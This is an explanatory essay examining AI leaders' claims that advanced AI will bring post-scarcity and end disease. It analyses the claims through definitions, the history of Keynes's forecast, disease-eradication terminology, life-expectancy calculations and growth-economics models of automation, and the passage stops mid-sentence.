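# Post-scarcity and the End of Disease: The Utopian Case for Advanced AI and Who Accepts It

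## The claim that AI will bring a utopia

The utopian case for artificial intelligence (AI) is that machines able to do most mental work better than people will make goods plentiful for everyone and end serious disease. Writers on the future have argued for versions of it since the 1960s. In the 2020s the heads of the largest AI companies began making it too, usually while warning that the same machines could do enormous harm.

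The best-known current versions of the claim come from four company leaders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told investors in a video of 10 November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and now chairs it, spoke in February 2026 of a future of "radical abundance", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fortune*. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog in February 2025 that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases", which PC Gamer reported. Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company behind the chatbot Grok, told *The Economist* on 23 July 2026 that the most likely outcome is "an age of amazing abundance" in which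 "anyone can have anything they can think of" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

The four statements commit their speakers to different things, though they sound alike. Altman writes about what we can imagine, Musk about what is most likely, and Amodei about what will have happened by a certain date.

### The basic terms

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all mental work and that its owners can run in very many copies. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, describes such a system in detail and calls it "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it works alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies,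 each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies matters as much as how brilliant each one is, because one more genius would change medicine only a little.

The leaders think such systems are near. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that another year or two of the current trend in AI progress would probably be enough to produce them. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that matches human thinking, felt "close at hand", as reported in AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

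Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Musk predicts something similar, guessing that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Usage is loose, and Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, applies the word to any AI with greater-than-human capabilities. Much of the utopian argument about medicine and cheap goods requires only advanced AI, not superintelligence, which would make it much harder to see how people would stay in charge.

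Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that someone means it to pursue. That someone could be the company that built the system, the person typing the request, a government, or humanity as a whole. A system that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders is aligned with the dictator. The definition also leaves open how far to idealise the goals. The system might follow an instruction as given, or aim at what the person would want after learning more and thinking longer. So the phrase "if alignment succeeds" has no fixed meaning until the speaker specifies whose goals the system pursues and how far they are idealised.

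AI safety professionals work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, through technical research, policy or philosophy. Some work at AI companies, as Joe Benton did before he left a safety team at Anthropic. He wrote in September 2026 that humanity "may not survive this transition". Benton described former colleagues who want to do right by the world but feel that their companies are caught in a race, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). AI researchers as a whole and AI company staff as a whole are different, much larger groups, and one group's beliefs are poor evidence of another's.

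### Four claims that people run together

"Pure utopia" is an informal label for the strongest form of the leaders' claim. It means a future with post-scarcity, no serious disease, and no grave, lasting harm. Post-scarcity means that everyone can have the goods they need, and most of those they want, for almost no labour or money.

This is a demanding standard, and some futures that AI leaders describe would fail it. In the June 2026 essay, Amodei warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Such an economy might produce more than enough for everyone but not distribute it to everyone. In the interview where he promised abundance, Musk also said humans were unlikely to be in control ten years later, and compared their position to that of chimpanzees relative to humans. Whether this future could be a pure utopia depends on whether permanently losing control is a grave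 harm in itself, even for people who have everything they ask for.

Someone who says that AI will bring a pure utopia may be making any of four claims:

1. **The possibility claim:** such a future could happen.
2. **The conditional claim:** it is likely if alignment succeeds.
3. **The overall claim:** it is likely, all things considered.
4. **The goal claim:** it is worth working for.

The possibility claim is the weakest, since it requires only that nothing in physics, biology or human society rules the future out. A person can accept it without accepting any stronger claim. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who has invested heavily in AI, came close to this position when he replied to Musk's prediction that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla said this would be so "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg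 (2026) explains that Khosla thinks earlier inventions such as the microprocessor amplified human brainpower, while AI replaces it. Output could therefore grow enough to give everyone a comfortable life. But Khosla also warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability, and he does not predict that governments will prevent this. Someone who shares his view and also believes that governments probably will not act can accept the possibility claim and deny the overall claim without contradiction.

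The conditional and overall claims come apart in a similar way, and a little arithmetic shows how. Write *U* for a pure utopia and *A* for success at alignment, and suppose that somebody does build advanced AI. Then

P(*U*) = P(*U* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*U* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A hypothetical person might think a pure utopia 70 per cent likely if alignment succeeds, give alignment a 60 per cent chance, and expect nothing good from misaligned AI. Their overall probability of a pure utopia would be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. Anyone with numbers like these accepts the conditional claim and rejects the overall one. Much of the disagreement between hopeful and fearful people in AI could in principle be about P(*A*) alone, with both sides agreeing on what success would bring.

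The strength of the conditional claim depends on what alignment means. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the claim is close to true by definition, at least for anyone who thinks humanity would want plenty and health. If it means only that AI obeys its owners, a good future also depends on what those owners choose.

Musk goes furthest of the four leaders, because "most likely outcome" is a version of the overall claim, though Musk makes an exception for a third world war. The interviewer recalled that Musk had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, a risk that is compatible with the prediction. Asked whether that view had changed, Musk said the risk was "not zero", and when pressed again on the number, talked about the eventual heat death of the universe.

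Amodei's position is closer to the conditional claim. On 12 September 2026 he published a call for the industry to slow down, in which he praised AI's benefits but wrote that "building it too fast is reckless" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*). He argued that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That advice makes sense only for someone who thinks the good outcome depends on what people do first. Musk and Altman endorsed the call the same day.

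The goal claim is about value, so it can't be settled by estimating how likely a utopia is. A person can think a pure utopia unlikely and still want to work towards it. Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, answered Amodei's ten-year prediction about disease with "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely". The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought, thinks it is a mistake to pick an ideal society now and steer towards it. He would aim instead for what he calls viatopia, a state from which humanity is well placed to reach a good future. One candidate is a long and stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life is. Someone who agrees with MacAskill could accept that plenty and health for all are achievable and still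 choose not to aim for a finished utopia.

### Forecasts, scenarios, goals and assumptions

Statements about the future also differ in kind, and the leaders' own words supply an example of each.

- A forecast is a prediction of what will happen. Altman made one in saying that in the 2030s intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant", as TechEconomy quotes him.
- A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, and it leaves open how likely the condition is. Musk said in November 2025 that, given continued improvement in AI and robotics, "money will stop being relevant", according to Fortune (2025).
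- A scenario is a description of one way things might go, with no probability attached. Amodei set out in 2024 to sketch a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right".
- A goal is something to aim at. Amodei wrote in the same essay that there has to be "something we're fighting for".
- An assumption is a statement that an argument takes as given, with no evidence offered for it there. Amodei put aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive and chose to "assume it will come reasonably soon".

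Most real statements mix these kinds of claim. Musk made his forecast conditional on continued progress but added "which seems likely", so his claim is close to a plain forecast. Amodei's 2024 essay mixes kinds throughout. It opens as a scenario, but he calls its contents predictions, says he means them "earnestly and sincerely", and grants that all of it could easily be wrong. Its best-known part, which argues that AI could greatly speed up biomedical research, both describes a result and gives reasons to expect it. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described the earlier essay as "the dream" of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

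The wording can also shift within weeks. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that promising an AI cure for cancer was "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people found it deceptive. In the September call to slow down, he said AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. In the investor video of 10 November he said the diseases "will be" relics, but also that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". Nine days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, he said AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", but that results so far were early and clinical trials would still take time, as reported in Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. On its own, a sentence with "could" supports only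 the possibility claim, whereas the sentence with "will" is a forecast that can be proved wrong at the end of 2036.

### Where the idea came from

The hope that progress would end scarcity is older than computers, and the economist John Maynard Keynes made a famous case for it in 1930. The version that relies on thinking machines is usually traced to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He added that the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", an early statement of what is now called the alignment problem.

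In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing to predict a complete transformation of human life in 2045, with disease and ageing defeated along the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that things have gone well and asks what people would do in a world whose practical problems AI has solved. Bostrom calls himself a "hopeful pessimist", according to Index.vn.

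AI companies turned the idea into a business plan. When Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". He recalled in a Stanford talk, reported by McDowell (2026), that people were quite confused. Musk says he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic. By Musk's own account, these moves unintentionally sped up AI.

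The companies now have a large financial stake in the promise. Amodei warned in 2024 that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and the November 2026 video was part of a campaign to sell shares. A financial motive is a reason to ask what else supports a prediction, though it does not make the prediction false.

The four claims in the utopian case rest on different grounds, so it matters who accepts each one and why. Biologists and economists can say a good deal about what is possible and how fast it could come. The conditional claim depends largely on politics and ownership. The overall claim also depends on the odds that alignment succeeds, a subject on which AI safety researchers have the most direct experience. The people who would have to live a life of plenty and health are as qualified as anyone to judge whether it is worth aiming for.

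## What would count as post-scarcity and as the end of disease

Whether post-scarcity and the end of disease are possible depends on how people define them. Much of the rich world already meets a loose enough definition of post-scarcity, but no technology could meet the strictest one. "The end of disease" has an equally wide range of meanings, from a new drug to a lifespan of 150 years.

### Plenty of what?

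To an economist, a good is scarce if using it for one purpose means giving up another. Lionel Robbins put this idea at the centre of his definition of economics in 1932. Scarcity in this sense has little to do with poverty. Even a billionaire's time is scarce, because an hour spent working can't be spent with family. Advanced AI would not end this kind of scarcity, since land, electricity and computer chips would still have competing uses in an economy that produced a thousand times as much as today's. That is a fair objection to the word "post-scarcity", but not to what AI leaders promise, because cheap food and free medicine don't require the end of all trade-offs.

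A more modest definition of post-scarcity requires abundance only in necessities. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh describes a "post-scarcity civilization" in which food, shelter, basic healthcare and everyday goods are so cheap that almost nobody has to worry about them. People could still want a larger house, a rarer experience or more than their neighbour has, and he expects money to still matter to those who do.

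A pure utopia requires more, with nearly everything plentiful enough that people also get most of what they want but don't need. Musk's "anything they can think of" is stronger still, because it includes everything people want, not just most of it.

Recorded music passes nearly every test. One more person playing a song uses very little electricity and leaves the song available to everyone else. Tap water is scarce in the economist's sense, since a farmer could use the same litre, but it is cheap enough that households in rich countries run the tap without thinking about the bill. Plenty in necessities would feel much like this, though it can be very local, as many people in poor countries have no safe tap at home.

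A flat in central Manhattan is harder to make abundant. Robots could build taller towers, and faster trains could bring more of the region within ten minutes of the centre. That might be enough for a buyer who wants floor space near good restaurants, but each new tower makes an unbroken view of Central Park harder to get. A front-row seat is harder still to make abundant. The singer can add nights and the hall can add seats, but a row is at the front only because other rows are behind it. A particular person's attention is also limited, because that person has 24 hours in a day however rich the world becomes. An AI companion might be endlessly attentive, and some people might come to prefer it, but it can't replace a father's attention for a child who wants it.

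In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch explained what the harder cases have in common. He separated the material economy, where industry can keep producing more with less labour, from the positional economy, which covers goods, jobs and social relationships whose scarcity is absolute or socially imposed, or that crowding spoils. In the narrow sense, a positional good is one whose value depends on others having less of it. Status is purely positional, while a university degree is partly so, because it teaches something but also helps its holder get ahead of people without one. If everyone gets a degree, employers can start asking for a second. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

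His argument poses a problem for any forecast of plenty. As people grow richer and satisfy their material wants, they spend more of their money on positional goods. Nobody can produce more of those, so the extra money raises their prices or lengthens the competition for them. Growth therefore shifts people's wants towards goods it can't supply, and AI that made every material good free would shift them further.

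This rules out Musk's version if being first counts as something people can think of, but it doesn't make post-scarcity impossible, because the definition covers only most of what people want. People can also create more contests. A town with a chess club, a choir and a climbing wall has more top places than a town with only a golf club, and the best climber may not care who wins at chess.

### Keynes's forecast of plenty

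Keynes's prediction of abundance is old enough to check. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he observed that living standards had at most doubled in the four thousand years before 1700 and had since risen much faster through compound growth. He predicted that by 2030 people in "progressive countries" would live between four and eight times as well as in 1930. They would need so little work that they might share it out in a fifteen-hour week, mainly to keep themselves contented.

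The first half of Keynes's forecast, that living standards would rise four- to eightfold in a century, has come true. Fourfold growth over a century takes only 1.4 per cent a year, and eightfold growth 2.1 per cent. By the usual historical estimates, income per person has risen roughly fivefold in Britain since 1930 and six- or sevenfold in the United States. Living standards reached his range even though his forecast was conditional on no important wars and no important increase in population, and both conditions failed badly.

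The fifteen-hour week never arrived. British workers, including part-timers, average about 32 hours a week. Even Germans, who work some of the shortest hours in the rich world, work around 1,300 hours a year, while fifteen hours every week without a holiday would total 780. The gap is smaller over a whole life, because people now study for longer and spend more years in retirement, but it remains large.

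One explanation is that most people never received the gains. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and argues that the well-off have received most of the gains from productivity growth since then. This can be only a partial explanation, since ordinary incomes are several times what they were in 1930 and many of the well-off also work long hours.

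Economists offered other answers in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of essays edited by Pecchi and Piga. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argued that higher wages let people afford more time off but also raise the pay they lose by taking it. Robert Frank, whose explanation was closer to Hirsch's, argued that people judge what they have by what others around them have, so the standard rises along with incomes. A couple who cut their hours while their neighbours did not could lose the house near the good school. Keynes had himself separated absolute needs, which we feel whatever others have, from needs that we satisfy only by rising above others. He allowed that the second kind might be insatiable, but he seems to have underrated how much of life it would take up.

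In theory, a British worker content with the average income of 1930 could now earn it by working about one day a week. Hardly anyone does, partly because wants have grown and partly because no one can now live a 1930 life at 1930 rents. Defining post-scarcity as having "most of what people want" therefore leaves open whether that means what people want today or what they will want as output grows. AI could plausibly supply nearly everything people want today, but if wants grow as fast as output, post-scarcity could stay permanently a few years off. A forecast of plenty is clear only if the forecaster specifies which wants it covers. Today's wants are much easier to satisfy, but people who have them all met may not feel that scarcity has ended.

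### What it means to end a disease

Public health specialists have more exact words. Dowdle (1998), in *The principles of disease elimination and eradication*, set out definitions from a workshop held the year before:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate effort keeps a disease down to a locally acceptable level, and has to continue | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination | Cases or infections fall to zero in one region, and the effort has to continue | Measles, polio |
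| Eradication | Infections fall to zero worldwide for good, and the effort can stop | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The germ no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None |

Even these words can mislead, because health agencies sometimes speak of eliminating a disease "as a public health problem" when they mean controlling it. The Carter Center, which runs disease campaigns in poor countries, gives the example of leprosy, which counts as eliminated in this sense when there is fewer than one case per 10,000 people. A world of eight billion could meet that standard with almost 800,000 cases.

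Dowdle defines eradication in terms of the germ that causes an infection. Most cancers are not caused by germs, so nobody can eradicate cancer as a whole in this sense. It can start in anyone's cells, so people will still need to prevent or treat it however good medicine becomes.

A cure ends a disease in a person who has it, while prevention stops the disease from starting. Neither removes the cause from the world. Amodei hopes today's children will grow up to hear of disease the way we hear of scurvy, smallpox or bubonic plague. Of these three, only smallpox has been eradicated. Scurvy returns whenever people go without vitamin C. Plague still circulates among wild rodents, and doctors can cure it with antibiotics if they treat it early enough.

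Only two diseases have met the full standard of eradication, and only one of them, smallpox, affected humans. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox gone in 1980, and rinderpest, a cattle disease, followed in 2011. Earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed. The campaigns against polio and guinea worm were already running when Dowdle wrote and have not finished.

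Much of the difficulty is biological. Eradication needs a way to interrupt transmission, a practical test that detects infection, and a germ that depends on humans to survive. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) explains that influenza and tetanus don't meet the last condition, because influenza also infects animals and the tetanus bacterium lives in the environment. An international task force assessed more than 80 infectious diseases in 1993 and judged six eradicable. Dowdle thought new tools could change such verdicts, and advanced AI might well supply some of those tools.

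Eradication is too strict a test for the end of disease. A world where hardly anyone falls seriously ill, and where those who do are cured, would meet a reasonable standard even if plague persisted in marmots. In public health terms, this would be control that keeps disease close to zero everywhere. That control would have to continue indefinitely, because the diseases would come back if clinics closed or the supply of vaccines stopped.

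Meeting even the easier standard is far harder than inventing a cure. Doctors have had drug combinations that cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, but the disease killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, according to WHO figures in Shetty (2026), *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*. Deaths had fallen by 35 per cent since 2015, but the rate of new cases had fallen by only 14 per cent, against a target of 50 per cent.

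WHO estimates that tuberculosis treatment has saved 86 million lives since 2000, as Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026) reports. But about 2.2 million of the people who fell ill in 2025 were undiagnosed or missing from official records. An estimated 370,000 had a strain resistant to rifampicin, one of the main drugs, and only 42 per cent of them were treated for it. Total funding was 30 per cent of the annual target for 2027. Better science could help with some of this, through a cheaper test, a shorter course of pills or an effective vaccine, but paying for clinics in places that lack them is a different problem. So "AI will cure most diseases" could come true while millions of people a year still died of them.

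### How many years cures would add

Suppose that everyone did get the cures. The effect on length of life would be smaller than most people expect, and a short calculation shows why. In adults, the yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, a pattern close to one that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Write the death rate at age *x* as *a* × 2^(*x*/8). If medicine cuts the rate at every age by a fraction *p*, the new rate at age *x* equals the old rate at age *x* − *s*, where

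*s* = 8 × log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

People then face the risks that people *s* years younger used to face, and on average they die about *s* years later.

| Cut in the death rate at every age | Years added | Life expectancy, starting from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 | 83 |
| 50% | 8 | 88 |
| 90% | 27 | 107 |
| 99% | 53 | 133 |
| About 99.8% | 70 | 150 |

Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries, but ending it would add only a little over three years to life expectancy, because a man cured of cancer at 78 still has the heart, arteries and brain of a 78-year-old. Researchers can check this figure against real populations with a cause-elimination life table, which re-estimates survival as if nobody died of the chosen cause, as *The price of curing cancer* explains. For Japan in 1995, *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* gives a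 gain of 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

Similarly, ending all cardiovascular disease would add only 2.87 years, according to *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases*, because many of the patients saved would die of diabetes, cancer or Alzheimer's within a couple of years. But ending every ageing-related disease together would raise global life expectancy by 17.4 years, to just over 90, according to *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*. It would go no higher because old people would still die of other causes, such as infections.

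That would be a great result, but it is far short of 150. Cutting death rates by 99.8 per cent would give an 80-year-old about the same risk of death as a ten-year-old has now. Curing every disease wouldn't achieve this, because accidents alone kill more people in their forties each year than such a cut would allow from all causes combined.

Slowing ageing changes a different part of the formula, the eight years that the death rate takes to double. If a treatment made the rate double every 16 years from the age of 30 and changed nothing else, life expectancy would rise from 80 to about 115, whereas halving the death rate adds eight years. Cutting death rates by roughly 80 per cent as well would raise life expectancy from 115 to 150. Doubling the human lifespan therefore requires both slower ageing and cures.

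No one yet knows whether human ageing can be slowed. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets, the drug rapamycin and genetic changes all postpone age-related diseases in animals and lengthen their maximum lifespan. Medicine has so far done little of this for people. According to Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026), a person who reached 100 in 1950 could expect to live another 1.1 years, and by 2023 that figure had risen by only 0.4 years.

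Amodei lists a doubled lifespan among the possible results of powerful AI, and he calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. He grants that this rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take different treatments, but he extends the trend anyway. The inference is weak because saving a child can add 70 years to one life, but a country can't keep making such gains once its children have stopped dying. The next doubling would also have to add about 75 years, compared with 35 for the last one.

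### Are lifespans already near a limit?

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to pass 85. He and his colleagues revisited the question in a 2024 *Nature Aging* paper, which Scientific American describes in *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. They searched death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States, for signs of "radical life extension". They use the term to mean a gain of about three years of life expectancy per decade, which was the twentieth-century pace.

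They found that gains had slowed almost everywhere. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that life expectancy across Hong Kong and the eight countries rose by 6.5 years over the whole period, or a little over two years per decade. On average, a girl born recently in these populations has a 5.1 per cent chance of reaching 100, and a boy 1.8 per cent.

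Their figures also suggest that the eight-year formula understates how far death rates must fall. By the formula, one extra year of life requires a cut of about 8 per cent. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that Olshansky and his colleagues put the cut at 9.5 per cent for men, to raise life expectancy from 82 to 83, and at 20.3 per cent for women, to raise it from 88 to 89. Death rates may double faster than every eight years in the longest-lived populations, but even a six-year doubling would put the cut at only 11 per cent, which doesn't explain the whole gap for women.

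Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, accepted the paper's data but criticized its title for calling radical life extension "implausible" in this century. He thinks the paper gives solid evidence that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, but no evidence that the breakthrough won't come. He seems right, and the researchers wrote that the limits they describe "are not brick walls". The data cover medicine from 1990 to 2019, so they can't show what medicine could do with advanced AI.

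*Human life expectancies are still rising*, by Vinicius and Migliano, disputes the trend itself. It tracks life expectancy in whichever population leads the world each year, and finds that this is still rising in a straight line, as it has since 1840. Vinicius and Migliano describe the two findings as complementary, and both can be true, since each country may slow down as it nears the lead while another overtakes it. But the straight line gives little reason to expect a lifespan of 150. The University of Southern Denmark, where some of this work began, puts the rise at nearly two and a half years per decade. At that rate, the leading country, where women now live to about 88, would take about 250 years to reach 150.

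In 2000 Steven Austad, a biologist who studies ageing, bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad says the 2024 paper has not changed his mind. They disagree about whether science will find a way to slow ageing in time, but Austad says they have always agreed that nobody will reach 150 unless it does.

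## The argument that AI will make goods abundant

Growth economists have turned the promise of plenty into an argument whose parts anyone can examine separately. It has five premises:

1. AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour.
2. Their owners can multiply them cheaply, so output grows with investment.
3. They also do research, so technology improves faster.
4. No remaining input holds output back.
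5. The prices of what people need therefore fall.

A tenfold rise in output within ten years is a convenient benchmark for "abundance soon". If the world shared that output equally, everyone would have more than twice today's average American income. Output would have to grow by an average of about 26 per cent a year. Wynne and Derr report in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* that American output per person has grown by roughly 1.9 per cent a year since 1870. At that rate, a tenfold rise would take around 120 years.

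### Replacing workers

Advanced AI does mental work, so the argument also depends on someone building robots that can do physical work, such as wiring a house or lifting a patient.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes both to see what follows. Restrepo, a Yale economist who discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, supposes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of useful work, controlling machines where the work is physical. He includes jobs that seem to need a human touch, because enough computing power might make up for its absence. An AI therapist that knew a patient perfectly, never tired and was always available might win over people who now insist on a human one.

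The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) are more cautious. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* lists jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as looking after a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs are needed for growth. He argues that AI completes ever longer tasks on its own, and that robot software now learns well enough that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

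AI's record in mental work supports this optimism much better than what robots have done so far. A company can copy software in seconds, but it has to manufacture each robot, and training data from the physical world costs far more to collect than text. Extending the trend from computer tasks to physical ones is therefore the weakest step in the case for full automation.

### Copying the replacements

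Investment normally brings diminishing returns when the number of workers stays the same. A bakery with two bakers, for example, gains almost nothing from a tenth oven. But if the owner could also buy machines that do the bakers' work, returns would stop diminishing, and the profits could pay for more ovens and more of these machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the cost of such a worker in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They used an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and found that hardware of that power cost about $15,000 a year at 2023 prices. The average American worker produces well over $100,000 of output a year, so the hardware would pay for itself in months. In their model, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its income would grow by more than 30 per cent a year, the threshold for what economists call explosive growth, even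 without new inventions.

The price could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the result no longer holds at 2023 prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and a single industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

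*GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI, follows the same loop in more detail. Investment buys chips and research, computing power grows, AI takes over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output goes back into chips. On the default settings, growth reaches 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely. The figure is too high partly because the model lets software replace any worker without needing a robot, as Epoch AI acknowledged when it released the model. The model also assumes that a single far-sighted planner makes all the investment decisions, with no doubt about whether AI will work. Leaving out progress in every technology except AI has the opposite effect and makes growth too slow. The simulation is good evidence that the loop is powerful in theory, but it is little help in predicting when growth will speed up.

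### Machines that do research

For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more ideas for improving technology. World economic growth rose from about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to 2.8 per cent in the twentieth century, according to an *Economist* article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. This feedback loop then weakened because richer families chose to have fewer children. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2021 report that AI could restore it, since an economy can turn extra output into AI researchers much faster than into human ones. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

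A rough calculation shows how the restored loop would work. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By a standard estimate for the American economy, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only a quarter. But suppose the economy doubles its machines, including its machine workers, as well as its research. The machines double output and the research raises that doubled output by a quarter, so output grows 2.5-fold. The economy then has proportionally more to invest in the next round, and growth speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still speeds up if doubling the machines raises output by only about 60 per cent.

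In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the mental labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human mental labour, so once the two are comparable in size, the combined total would rise sharply. They think a century of technological progress would then probably take less than ten years.

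They also grant that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science advancing quickly while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments lag. The economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors raised a different objection in 2017, writing that AI might help the fishermen without changing what is in the pond. If few cheap ways to make energy or steel remain to be discovered, more researchers won't create them. Goods could still become abundant, because copying workers raises output even with existing technology, so faster research strengthens the argument but isn't its only support.

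### Why unlimited output of most things may not be enough

The main economic objection is that tasks depend on one another. A hospital with free, perfect diagnosis still needs someone to turn patients in their beds. Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 1 or more, a large enough surplus of one task can replace any other. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and no amount of one makes up for having none of another.

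The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5. Write *s* for each task's share of spending today, and *A* for its productivity compared with today. Output, also compared with today, is then

*Y* = 1 / (*s*₁/*A*₁ + *s*₂/*A*₂ + … + *s*ₙ/*A*ₙ).

If AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive and doesn't change the rest, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times today's. If productivity in that half becomes unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1/0.5. Unlimited productivity in 95 per cent of tasks would raise output twentyfold, to 1/0.05.

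The same calculation explains Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did in Schubert's day. But the players' wages have to rise with everyone else's, or they would leave for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As machines improve, the work they can't do makes up a larger share of the economy. In the example with a tenfold gain, the half of the economy that AI didn't affect goes from 50 per cent of spending to 91 per cent.

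Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. He and Tonetti estimate that unlimited productivity in everything software now does would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software is only about 2 per cent of the economy. Doing the same for all mental work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. This second estimate assumes a σ of 0.3. At 0.5, weak links would limit output less, and the gain would be a half.

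Jones and Tonetti also asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and to estimate when machines took over each one, a method they describe as "heroic". By this measure machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, while growth stayed close to 2 per cent a year, so an economy can evidently automate most of its work without explosive growth.

The formula leaves out one important thing, which is that workers can move. If machines take over 90 per cent of tasks, the people who did them can crowd into the other 10 per cent and do ten times as much of each. Erdil and Besiroglu include this shift, and the gain becomes a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The effect on other cases is just as large:

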